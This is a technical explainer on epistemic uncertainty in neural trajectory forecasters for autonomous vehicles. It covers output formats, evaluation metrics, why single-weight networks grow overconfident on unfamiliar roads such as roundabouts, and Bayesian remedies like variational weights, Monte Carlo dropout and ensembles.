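# Epistemic uncertainty in trajectory prediction for self-driving cars

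## How trajectory forecasters work and what their probabilities mean

Trajectory forecasting is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. First, perception turns camera, radar and laser scanner readings into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with a record of how each has been moving. The forecaster then uses a road user's recent motion, the map and the surrounding traffic to produce possible future paths with probabilities. Planning then uses these forecasts to choose the car's own path.

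Those probabilities matter as much as the paths, because a planner waiting to turn across an oncoming van should act differently if the van has a 97% chance of going straight than if it has a 50% chance. Most forecasters are neural networks that learn from logged driving, and a network can assign a 97% probability to a path even on a kind of road that never appeared in its logs. That probability leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more relevant data could reduce.

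### Inputs and outputs

Older forecasters take an image of the scene from above as input. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) draws the drivable area, the crossings and the other road users at 10 centimetres per pixel, with faded boxes for past positions. The image covers 40 metres ahead of the vehicle whose path is being predicted, 10 metres behind it and 25 metres to each side. Newer forecasters mostly take lists of coordinates. *MultiPath++* (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021) represents lanes, crossings and stop lines as chains of short straight segments, and each road user as a sequence of positions, speeds, headings and sizes.

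Public datasets set how much history a forecaster receives and how far ahead it must predict. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a forecaster uses one second of history to predict the next eight. *MotionLM* (2023) describes the required output as six paths per road user, each with a likelihood. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of history and requires a forecast of the next six, according to *JointMotion* (2024). The smaller nuScenes dataset holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. In all three, each scene records only the future that happened, so if a driver turned left but might have turned right, the data doesn't show the alternative.

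Forecasters express the range of possible futures in three common ways. The simplest is a choice from a menu. Phan-Minh and colleagues fixed a set of candidate paths, or anchors, before training. They started from 20,000 recorded paths and picked anchors one at a time, always taking the path that covered the most others still without a close match. Fewer than 2,000 anchors were enough to stay within 2 metres of six-second paths. For a scene x the network then outputs a score fₖ(x) for each anchor k, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

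p(anchor k | x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x)

These sum to one whatever the scene, including a scene that makes no sense.

A second format is a mixture of Gaussians over future positions. Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, split the problem into intent (which manoeuvre) and control (how exactly the driver carries it out). Each anchor gets a probability πₖ. Around each anchor, at each time step t, the network places a Gaussian with mean mₖₜ and covariance Cₖₜ, which on a map looks like an ellipse that usually grows with time:

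p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) ∏ₜ N(yₜ; mₖₜ(x), Cₖₜ(x))

Here y is the whole future path and yₜ is the position at step t. Chai and colleagues tested the mixture on an artificial three-way junction where simulated drivers went left, straight and right with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and it recovered those probabilities. A network limited to one Gaussian path predicted the average of the three branches, a path no simulated driver took.

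The third format is a set of samples from a generative model. *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023) starts from random noise and runs a network that removes the noise in 32 steps, leaving a plausible path for every road user in the scene. Each new sample gives another possible future, and the share of samples in which the van turns left serves as the probability of a left turn. Forecasting all road users jointly avoids futures in which two cars occupy the same spot. Chai and colleagues had objected to sampling because it is unclear how many samples are needed to estimate the chance that a pedestrian steps out. *MotionDiffuser* partly answers that objection because it can compute the exact log-probability of each sample.

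Some forecasters give each path a score that is not a probability. The forecaster in *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which won Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge, scores each path between 0 and 1, but the scores need not sum to one. According to the paper, the ranking of these scores is enough for planning. Other forecasters give no score at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) starts from a highway model that outputs a single path with no measure of confidence.

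### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) uses the common example of a car approaching a T-junction. The training logs contain thousands of similar junctions, where about half the drivers turned left and half turned right. A forecast of 50% each way is correct, and another thousand junctions in the logs would not change it. Uncertainty that more training data would not remove is called aleatoric.

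If the same car is at the entrance to a roundabout and the logs contain no roundabouts, the network still has to output probabilities. They may be 50/50 or 90/10, but the training data give no basis for any split. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred logged roundabouts would reduce it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the forecaster receives as input. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*, trace aleatoric uncertainty to the factors behind a driver's decision that the model cannot observe. If the input leaves out indicator lights, a signalled turn looks random, and more logs of the same kind won't help, though a camera that reads indicators would. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, count both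 unfamiliar scenes and a model's limited ability to represent its data among the sources of epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction is hard to make in practice because the output can be identical in the two cases. A planner that receives 50/50 at both the T-junction and the roundabout cannot distinguish the well-supported forecast from the arbitrary one.

### Averaging over the weights

The difference becomes visible once the forecast takes the network's weights into account. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. Write W for the weights and D for the training data. Any one setting of W gives a forecast p(y | x, W). Distelzweig and colleagues point out that the available data often favour no single setting: many fit the logs about equally well. Probability theory then prescribes an average over all of them, each counted in proportion to how plausible the data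 make it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

The factor p(W | D) is the posterior, the distribution over weights after training data have been taken into account. A point-estimate network replaces the whole integral with one value, Ŵ:

p(y | x, D) ≈ p(y | x, Ŵ)

This amounts to treating Ŵ as certain. For MultiPath, for example, Chai and colleagues chose the weights that gave the recorded paths the highest likelihood, and kept only that set. The model predicts a distribution over futures, with several manoeuvres and an ellipse at every time step, but its weights are still a point estimate. Distelzweig and colleagues judge that most current forecasters account for aleatoric uncertainty only.

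Averaging the probabilities from all plausible settings of the weights can hide disagreement between them. Suppose that every plausible setting gives 50/50 at the T-junction, while at the roundabout half of the settings give 90% to the first exit and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50/50 in both cases, even though the settings disagree sharply at the roundabout. A point-estimate network uses only one setting, so at the roundabout it would have reported either 90% or 10%, with no sign that another setting fit the logs equally well and gave the reverse.

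Distelzweig and colleagues measure the disagreement with entropy, written H, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin:

epistemic uncertainty = H(y | x, D) − average over W of H(y | x, W)

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged forecast, and the second is the aleatoric part. The total is one bit in both scenes. At the T-junction, the average entropy of the individual forecasts is also one bit, so the epistemic part is zero. At the roundabout, each forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* makes the same split using covariances instead of entropies. Distelzweig and colleagues consider variance less suitable when a forecast has several separate branches.

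The subtraction measures only disagreement among plausible settings of the weights, so the epistemic term is zero if they all produce the same wrong forecast at the roundabout. No one can compute the integral exactly for a modern network, so the accuracy of the estimate also depends on how well a substitute, such as a handful of separately trained networks, approximates the posterior.

### Measuring accuracy and honesty

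Researchers score forecasters with a small set of measures, and these differ mainly in how much the stated probabilities count.

| Measure | What it computes | Role of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | Average distance, over all time steps, between the true path and the closest of k forecast paths | They only decide which k paths enter |
| minFDE | The same distance at the final time step | As for minADE |
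| Miss rate | Share of cases in which none of the k paths comes close enough to the true one | As for minADE |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | How well confidence scores put matching paths above the others, averaged over types of motion | Only their order counts |
| Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the true path | Full |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, averaged over groups of forecasts with similar confidence | Full |
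| Brier score | Distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, coded 1 for the option that occurred and 0 for the rest | Full |
| AUROC | Chance that a score ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other; 0.5 is guessing | Only the order of the score counts |

Metric definitions vary between benchmarks. On nuScenes, a miss usually means an error above 2 metres, as in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's dataset, sets separate error limits along and across the direction of travel, and both widen with speed and time. Phan-Minh and colleagues report a hit rate, the reverse of a miss rate, and calculate final displacement error (FDE) for only the most likely path.

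The distance measures rightly avoid penalizing a forecaster for offering a left turn as well as a right turn when the driver goes right. But they ignore how the forecaster divides probability between those paths. If a forecaster outputs two accurate paths at the T-junction, its minADE with k = 2 is the same whether it assigns them probabilities of 50/50 or 99/1. Log-likelihood distinguishes the two forecasts. If drivers split evenly, the 50/50 forecast scores −0.69 on average (in natural logarithms) and the 99/1 forecast scores −2.31.

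*Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) shows that best-of-many scoring, in which a model draws many samples and is scored on the closest, can favour the wrong probabilities. Thiede and Brahma prove that the best strategy is to sample from a density roughly proportional to the square root of the true one. If two equally shaped branches have true probabilities of 90% and 10%, the model scores best by giving them about 75% and 25%. This is because extra samples on the common branch improve the score little, while having no sample on the rare branch can worsen it a lot. Their clearest numerical check used a one-dimensional Gaussian, and the distortion may be milder for a path with dozens of coordinates. They recommend reporting log-likelihood alongside the closest sample's distance.

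Results on real driving data are consistent with this. When Chai and colleagues made a single-path network predict its own spread as well as its path, its average displacement error rose from 1.17 to 1.41. The same change lowered a multi-path network's error from 1.37 to 1.23, so the distance score doesn't consistently reward reporting spread. A forecaster can also score better on distance but worse on ranking. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on Waymo's validation data, an earlier forecaster, QCNet, had the better minADE (0.512 against 0.524) but the worse mAP (0.445 against 0.451).

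Log-likelihood and calibration error describe a forecaster's performance only on the scenes in the test set, which usually come from the same cities and roads as the training logs. A network can be well calibrated on those scenes and still output arbitrary probabilities at a roundabout if it was trained on none. Itkina and Kochenderfer therefore use AUROC to test whether confidence is higher for correct forecasts than for incorrect ones, and whether it is higher for in-distribution (ID) scenes, which resemble the training data, than for out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes, which do not. A high AUROC on the second test doesn't mean the probabilities are right, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked.

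### Kinds of unfamiliar scene

"Out-of-distribution" covers several kinds of change, and a method that handles one may fail on another. A new road layout, such as a roundabout, changes which paths are possible. A new city changes lane widths, junction design, local habits and sometimes the side of the road people drive on, all at once. New traffic behaviour can also occur on a familiar road. Li and colleagues examined the shift from low-speed to high-speed driving, and Itkina and Kochenderfer trained on slower road users and tested on faster ones.

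Experiments often mix different kinds of change between training and test data. For their map test, Itkina and Kochenderfer trained on Singapore scenes without roundabouts or big streets and tested on Boston scenes whose descriptions mention a roundabout. The layout, the city and the side of the road that cars drive on all changed, and the Boston set still included some straight stretches. Readers therefore can't tell from a high detection score on such a split which change the method detected.

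Perception faults can degrade a forecaster's input even on an ordinary road. Distelzweig and colleagues imitated such faults by setting half of every vehicle's history to zero, deleting three quarters of the lanes, or reversing or shuffling the target vehicle's past positions. These scenes differ from the training data, so epistemic uncertainty should rise. Deleting lanes and history also removes information about where a driver is going, so even an ideal forecaster would have to spread its probabilities more widely.

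## Why a single set of weights can be overconfident on an unfamiliar road

A forecaster is overconfident when the probability it assigns to an outcome exceeds how often that outcome occurs over many similar scenes. If it gives 50% to each of two roundabout exits and drivers split evenly, its first choice is wrong half the time, but it is not overconfident because its probabilities are correct. If it gives 97% to the first exit at every roundabout and only 60% of drivers take that exit, it is overconfident, even though its first choice is right more often.

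Almost any forecaster will make larger errors on a kind of road that is missing from its training logs, but a network with a single set of weights may not become less confident as it becomes less accurate. Five theoretical mechanisms could explain this, most of them worked out on image classifiers. Measurements of CoverNet's overconfidence on held-out roads come later.

### The training loss covers only the training roads

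Maximum likelihood training looks for the weights that give the recorded futures the highest probability. Take the simplest case, a forecast of one coordinate by one Gaussian. For scene x the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ(x). If r is the residual, the gap between the predicted mean and the vehicle's true position, each logged example adds this amount to the loss (leaving out a constant):

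log σ(x) + r² / (2σ(x)²)

The first term penalises a wide Gaussian and the second penalises one that is too narrow for the error. Over many similar scenes, their sum is smallest when σ² equals the average r². The network therefore learns to output roughly the size of its own errors on each kind of logged scene.

The training loss includes only scenes in the logs. If the logs contain no roundabouts, the predicted standard deviation σ at a roundabout depends on weights fitted to other roads. Suppose that errors are typically 1 metre on the logged roads and 4 metres at a roundabout, but the network outputs σ = 1 for both. The Gaussian then gives an error of 4 metres or more a probability of about 1 in 16,000. A 4-metre error would add 8 to the loss at σ = 1 and only 1.9 at σ = 4, but the training data contained no such error, so training did not increase σ.

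*Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that mixture forecasters output a single estimate of each component's mean and covariance, which may no longer be effective on unseen roads because training optimises it on the logged ones. This shows only that training doesn't constrain the spread on unseen roads, where it could be too wide as easily as too narrow. A network might learn from ordinary bends that its errors grow with curvature, and so predict a suitably wide Gaussian at the roundabout. The spread is more likely to be too narrow if it depends mainly on inputs that look the same on familiar and unfamiliar roads, such as speed.

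### Many weight settings fit the logs, and training keeps one

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper compares such a pipeline to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which can have many solutions. Which predictor the pipeline returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

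On ordinary streets, a car's heading nearly always matches the direction of its lane. One network could learn to extend the heading and another to follow the lane, and both would fit the driving logs. At the entrance to a roundabout, the car points at the central island while the lane bends around it. The first network predicts that the car will drive across the island, the second predicts that it will go around, and each may assign its prediction a probability of 95%.

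A single network's forecast leaves out this disagreement among plausible settings of the weights. If training picks one setting at random, with probability proportional to how plausible it is given the data, the entropy of its forecast is lower than the total uncertainty, on average, by exactly the epistemic uncertainty (0.53 bits in the earlier roundabout example). A test on familiar roads doesn't reveal the problem, because the plausible settings agree there. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that validation on familiar data doesn't reliably pick the model that will do best elsewhere, and that the usual practice of training one model hides the alternatives.

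D'Amour and colleagues changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, and got predictors that had equal test scores but diverged on stress tests. They found this underspecification in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They did not test trajectory forecasters, although Distelzweig and colleagues consider those underspecified too.

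There is also evidence that varied training data reduces the problem. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, provides several training domains for each task. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, it reports an average standard deviation in performance of 2.6% on unfamiliar domains and 2.0% on familiar ones. The paper suggests that these figures may be close because the training domains are varied and models are chosen using an unfamiliar validation set. Two networks with the same average score can still disagree, however, because they can make their errors on different roads.

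### Far from the data, ReLU logits keep growing

Underspecification explains why the choice between two confident forecasts may be arbitrary, but not why either forecast is so confident. In classifiers, including forecasters that choose among anchors, that confidence comes partly from how the network extrapolates.

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise affine. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within region l its scores, or logits, are f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, where Vˡ is a fixed matrix and aˡ a fixed vector. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens when someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α. For almost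 every x there is a class k such that

exp fₖ(αx) / Σᵢ exp fᵢ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem has these conditions:

- The logits are a piecewise affine function of the input. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers qualify, as do average and max pooling, provided that the activations are ReLU or the similar leaky ReLU and the output layer is linear.
- No matrix Vˡ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.
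- The result holds for almost every direction x, so there may be exceptions, but they make up a negligible share of all directions.
- α can grow without limit, which requires an unbounded input space.

The proof relies on the number of regions being finite. As α grows, the point αx moves along a straight line away from the origin, and beyond some distance it stays in one region. Each logit is then a straight-line function of α. If one logit has a larger slope than all the others, the gap between it and them keeps growing, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

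An example with two anchors shows the effect. Let x be a road-curvature feature that ranges from 0 to 1 in the training logs. Anchor A follows the bend, anchor B cuts across it, and the fitted network gives A a logit 2x higher than B's. The probability of A is then

p(A | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

| Curvature feature x | Logit gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (edge of the training range) | 2 | 0.88 |
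| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The logs support the figure of 0.88 because they include roads with curvature close to 1. They contain no evidence for the last row, where the network has extended a straight line to five times the training range. Suppose drivers' behaviour stops changing beyond x = 1, so that 12% still take B at x = 5. The forecast gives B a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so B would occur about 2,600 times as often as predicted.

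A common fix for overconfident classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T. With T = 2, the probability of A at x = 5 falls to 0.993, but it climbs back to 0.99995 by x = 10. Hein and colleagues point out more generally that rescaling slows the growth in confidence but doesn't stop it.

This result may carry over to driving only in part. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and CoverNet's main input is such an image. Road curvature is also bounded, because roads are built no tighter than a car can turn. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence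 can't approach 100% far from the training data. Layer normalisation is a standard part of transformers, the architecture behind many recent forecasters. Batch normalisation, which takes its scale from the training set, does not bound the logits.

A bound on the logits can still be too loose to help. In the example, a cap of 10 on the logit gap would still permit a probability of 0.99995. The greater difficulty for the ReLU argument is that an unfamiliar road is often not far from the data in any single direction. City logs already contain street corners as tight as a roundabout, so what is new is the combination of a tight curve, one-way circulation and several exits close together. The theorem does not cover new combinations of ordinary values.

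### An unfamiliar road can produce familiar features

Most forecasters have an encoder that turns the scene into a list of numbers called features, and an output head that turns those features into paths and probabilities. An encoder can give different scenes the same features, which researchers call feature collapse. If it gives a roundabout the same features as an ordinary right-hand bend, the head produces the same forecast with the same confidence for both.

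van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated it on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training points. They also passed a grid of unrelated points through the trained encoder, which squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. One marked point, far from both clusters in the original plane, landed on top of the training data.

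Some collapse is a normal result of learning. A classifier needs to keep only the differences that help it separate the training classes. If the logs contain no roundabouts, no training example requires the encoder to keep a roundabout distinct from a bend. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' study, the training objective also encouraged collapse. The models' output head was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally rises with distance from the training data, and part of its training objective improved as the features drew closer to a line. The collapse therefore prevented the head from expressing epistemic uncertainty, which it was designed to do.

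The same researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how well the models' uncertainty separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers. One model with an unconstrained encoder had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly. With an encoder constrained to preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959 and the accuracy 95.7%. For a second type of model, the AUROC was 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a toy example in which networks with and without collapse have the same test accuracy, so collapse can't be detected from accuracy alone.

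The constraint in these experiments is called bi-Lipschitz. For any two inputs x and x′, the distance between their features must stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

K₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ · d(x, x′)

The lower bound prevents collapse and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. Researchers often loosen the constraint beyond the point where the mathematical guarantee holds, because the looser version usually works better, according to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021).

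Feature collapse and growing logits can have opposite effects on a forecast's confidence. If the encoder in the two-anchor example treated every curvature above 1 as 1, the forecast at x = 5 would be 0.88 instead of 0.99995. This less extreme forecast would happen to be correct if drivers' behaviour levels off above 1. But the features would be the same as those for a curvature of 1, so any detector that relied on them would fail to recognise the road as new.

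### Logs of straight driving make the map easy to ignore

Much of the driving in public datasets is easy to predict from past motion. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) found that nearly 70% of the heading angles in the training set lie within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead. Both figures describe the recording car, but the vehicles around it were on the same roads. A forecaster that extends a vehicle's current motion will be accurate in most such scenes, so it needs to learn less about how lanes guide traffic to do well in training.

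Researchers have found this pattern in trained forecasters. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values, which estimate an input's contribution by comparing performance with and without it, averaged over combinations of the other inputs. They removed a neighbouring road user by cutting it out of the scene, and the target's own history by replacing it with that of a stationary road user. On standard benchmarks, including nuScenes, the forecasters they tested relied on the target's own past and made no use of neighbours. The same kinds of model did use neighbours to some extent on sports-tracking data, where players constantly react to one another. The designs could therefore use this information, but the driving data hadn't required it. *Raising context awareness in motion forecasting* (2021) similarly found that leading forecasters relied too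 heavily on a vehicle's dynamics and failed to use semantic cues in the scene.

Systems that plan the car's own path show a more drastic version of this problem. When Li, Yu and colleagues gave a planner called VAD blank camera images, its perception failed completely but its planned paths barely worsened, because it still received the car's speed. A small network that used only the car's motion and a driving command, with no cameras, had an average error of 0.35 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.37 for VAD. However, its paths hit the road edge 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59% for UniAD, a planner that used cameras. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that VAD's error rose by more than 800% when the speed input was set to zero. These results concern planning, where the system receives the car's own speed and instructions, so they are only indirect evidence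 about forecasts of other road users.

A model that neglects the map becomes overconfident because a car approaching a roundabout moves much like a car approaching an ordinary junction. If the model bases its probabilities mainly on past motion, it assigns the same probabilities at the roundabout as it did on roads where simple extrapolation was usually right. Later tests on artificially generated roads examine one symptom of this, forecasts that leave the road.

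This mechanism also limits how much averaging over weights can help. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified failures, where equally good networks disagree, from structural ones, where training on the same data leads every network to the same faulty rule. If every network learns to ignore the map because the training data contain mostly straight driving, the failure is structural, and comparing the networks' predictions won't reveal it.

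The strongest evidence that forecasters neglect the map dates from 2021, and forecasters have changed since. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) attributes the strong results of LaneGCN, HiVT and MTR, which take lane geometry as input, to structured scene encoding. But a high benchmark score doesn't measure how much a model depends on the map, particularly if most of the test scenes are on straight roads.

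### A point estimate permits overconfidence but does not entail it

Networks with fixed weights can avoid near-certainty on inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on how close the input is to the training examples. Every logit approaches zero far from all of those examples, so the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. For ordinary networks, they proposed adding noise images to training and penalising confident predictions on them.

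Rashid and colleagues keep an ordinary network with a single set of weights and add an extra class meaning "none of these". Its logit is a sum of the squared features multiplied by positive weights, plus a constant, so it exceeds the other logits, which are linear in the features, once the features are large enough. In the two-anchor example, give A the logit 2x, B the logit 0 and the extra class the logit x² − 4. At x = 1 the probability of A is 0.88. At x = 5 it is about 0.00002, and nearly all the probability goes to "none of these".

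That guarantee covers inputs far from the training data. To recognise unfamiliar inputs closer to that data, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate set of unfamiliar examples, which someone has to choose in advance. The method also depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives a roundabout the same features as a bend, the extra logit can't grow. Rashid and colleagues also point out that Bayesian neural networks are not guaranteed to have the best possible confidence far from the data. Fixed weights are therefore one cause of overconfidence, but replacing them with a distribution doesn't automatically prevent it.

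Some confident errors come mostly from the inputs rather than the weights. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a forecaster that correctly models a driver's intention to follow the lane, but receives a map in which sensor noise has produced a sharp turn that isn't there, so its forecast is confident and wrong. Models with other plausible weights would receive the same faulty map, so they might well predict the same wrong path. Missing inputs cause errors too, as in Distelzweig and colleagues' scenes with deleted lanes and histories.

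The output format can also cause overconfidence. Itkina and Kochenderfer used a set of 64 anchor paths in their experiments. If no anchor in a set goes three quarters of the way around a roundabout, the model cannot predict that path whatever its weights, and the softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the anchors in the set.

### Broader data as the direct cure

If a forecaster's training data contains no roundabouts, the simplest response is to record some and train on them. In the two-anchor example, recordings with curvatures up to 5 would show whether the logit gap should keep growing. They would also supply residuals for fitting the spread, and they would make the difference between a roundabout and a bend useful for prediction, so training would favor an encoder that preserves it. Without data showing which exit drivers take, a distribution over the weights can at best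 make the forecast at the roundabout suitably vague.

Extra training data helps only if it is relevant. Another thousand hours of driving on straight streets would leave the forecast at the roundabout as arbitrary as before, and would increase the share of scenes in which past motion is enough to predict the path. Tests across datasets and cities, described later, measure how much extra data helps in practice.

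Lu and colleagues say that a large and varied training set can reduce the loss of performance on unfamiliar roads, but may take a prohibitive amount of time and computing. Itkina and Kochenderfer argue, more fundamentally, that nobody can foresee every scenario a car will meet. Roadworks, for example, constantly create new layouts. The car therefore needs some indication when its forecast has little support in the training data.

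An indication that a road is unfamiliar would also help developers decide what to log. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) requires any measure of epistemic uncertainty to fall when previously unseen samples are added to the training set. A developer could use a measure that meets this requirement to find the roads where new recordings would improve the forecaster most, then check that uncertainty on those roads falls after retraining.

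## Putting a distribution over the network's weights

To average its forecasts over the posterior, a forecaster needs to know how plausible each setting of the weights W is after training on the logs D. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

p(W | D) ∝ p(D | W) p(W)

The likelihood p(D | W) is the probability of the recorded futures given the weights W. The prior p(W) is the distribution the designer assumes for the weights before training, usually a Gaussian centred on zero.

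Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a modern network, so practical methods replace it with a simpler distribution, q(W). The choice of q determines how much computation the method needs and which alternative weight settings the average includes.

| Method | Source of the different weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variational weights | A learned mean and spread for every weight | Slow training, several passes per forecast |
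| Monte Carlo dropout | Random deletion of units in one trained network | Several passes per forecast |
| Deep ensemble | Separate training runs | Several training runs, several passes per forecast |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around one trained solution | Measuring the curvature of the loss after training |
| Spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) | A Gaussian over the output layer only | A modified encoder and output layer |

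### Learning a spread for every weight

Variational inference gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts these numbers to maximise

average over q of log p(D | W) − KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term favours weights that fit the logs. On its own it would shrink σ towards zero, because random variation in the weights usually worsens the fit. The KL term pulls each weight's distribution towards the prior, so a weight that hardly affects the fit keeps a wide spread.

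At each training step, the software draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian, sets the weight to μ + σε, and uses the resulting error to adjust μ and σ. To make a forecast, it draws several sets of weights, runs the network once with each, and averages the probabilities.

Most versions treat the weights as independent, which leaves out many plausible settings. Suppose the logs determine only the sum of two weights, so that 1 and 1 fit as well as 5 and −3. The true posterior is a long, narrow, diagonal ridge that contains both pairs. Independent Gaussians can't follow the diagonal, and a narrow distribution inside the ridge scores better on the training objective than a wide one that also covers badly fitting pairs. The averaged forecast may therefore leave out 5 and −3, even if that pair gives a different forecast at a roundabout.

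Training is also slow. In *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024) report that CoverNet took about 120 hours to train with variational weights and 6 hours without them, using a tenth of the nuScenes data and one graphics processor. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) note that variational inference became harder to solve and required more computation as networks grew more complex.

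A forecaster can avoid the repeated passes by keeping a single set of weights after variational training, but it then can't average predictions across different weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) report results for a CoverNet of this kind, which had also learned beforehand which paths stay on the road. Its most likely path was more accurate than plain CoverNet's, with an average error of 4.55 metres against 4.92, but its calibration error was worse, at 0.18 against 0.05.

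### Switching units off at random

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each pass through the network uses a different subset of the units, and ten passes give ten forecasts to average. Each random selection is equivalent to setting some of the weights to zero, which is why Distelzweig and colleagues describe the method as a form of approximate variational inference.

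*Risk-aware Vehicle Motion Planning Using Bayesian LSTM-Based Model Predictive Control* (Huang and Jafari, 2023) uses dropout to estimate uncertainty in the predicted positions of vehicles in New Brunswick, New Jersey. The model is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Its input is a vehicle's current state and two previous states, each described by 23 features from roadside video. A small layer of ten units, with a dropout rate of 0.5, then outputs the next position. Repeated passes give a mean position and a standard deviation. The paper illustrates the weights of a Bayesian network as bell curves, but its model doesn't learn a spread for each weight, so all the variation between passes comes from dropout.

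Their variance formula includes only differences between passes and omits the driver's own unpredictability. The spread therefore isn't a full forecast of where the vehicle might go, although the car's controller uses it to calculate collision risk. They also label three standard deviations either side of the mean a 95% interval, but for a Gaussian that range covers 99.7%, and a 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard deviations either side. According to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a Bayesian LSTM for pedestrians models both kinds of uncertainty. It predicts a distribution over the pedestrian's bounding box to capture aleatoric uncertainty and uses a posterior over the parameters to capture epistemic uncertainty.

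Another weakness of dropout is that the designer usually sets the rate by hand. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate, but with a fixed rate, dropout's estimate of it may not. Suppose a network's output is a weight w times a feature x, and dropout at a rate of 0.5 either deletes this term or doubles it, which keeps the average at wx. The standard deviation is |wx|, whether the logs contain a hundred examples or a million. A large network can reduce this variation by learning to rely on many units, and the designer can tune the rate, but the standard procedure doesn't tie the spread to the amount of data.

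### Training several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same logs from different random starting weights. The forecaster takes an unweighted average of their outputs. Because their starting weights differ, one network might learn to predict that a car will keep its heading, and another that it will follow the lane. A variational distribution centred on the heading rule would mostly contain small variations of that rule. An ensemble can include both rules, but it leaves out the similar weight settings around each.

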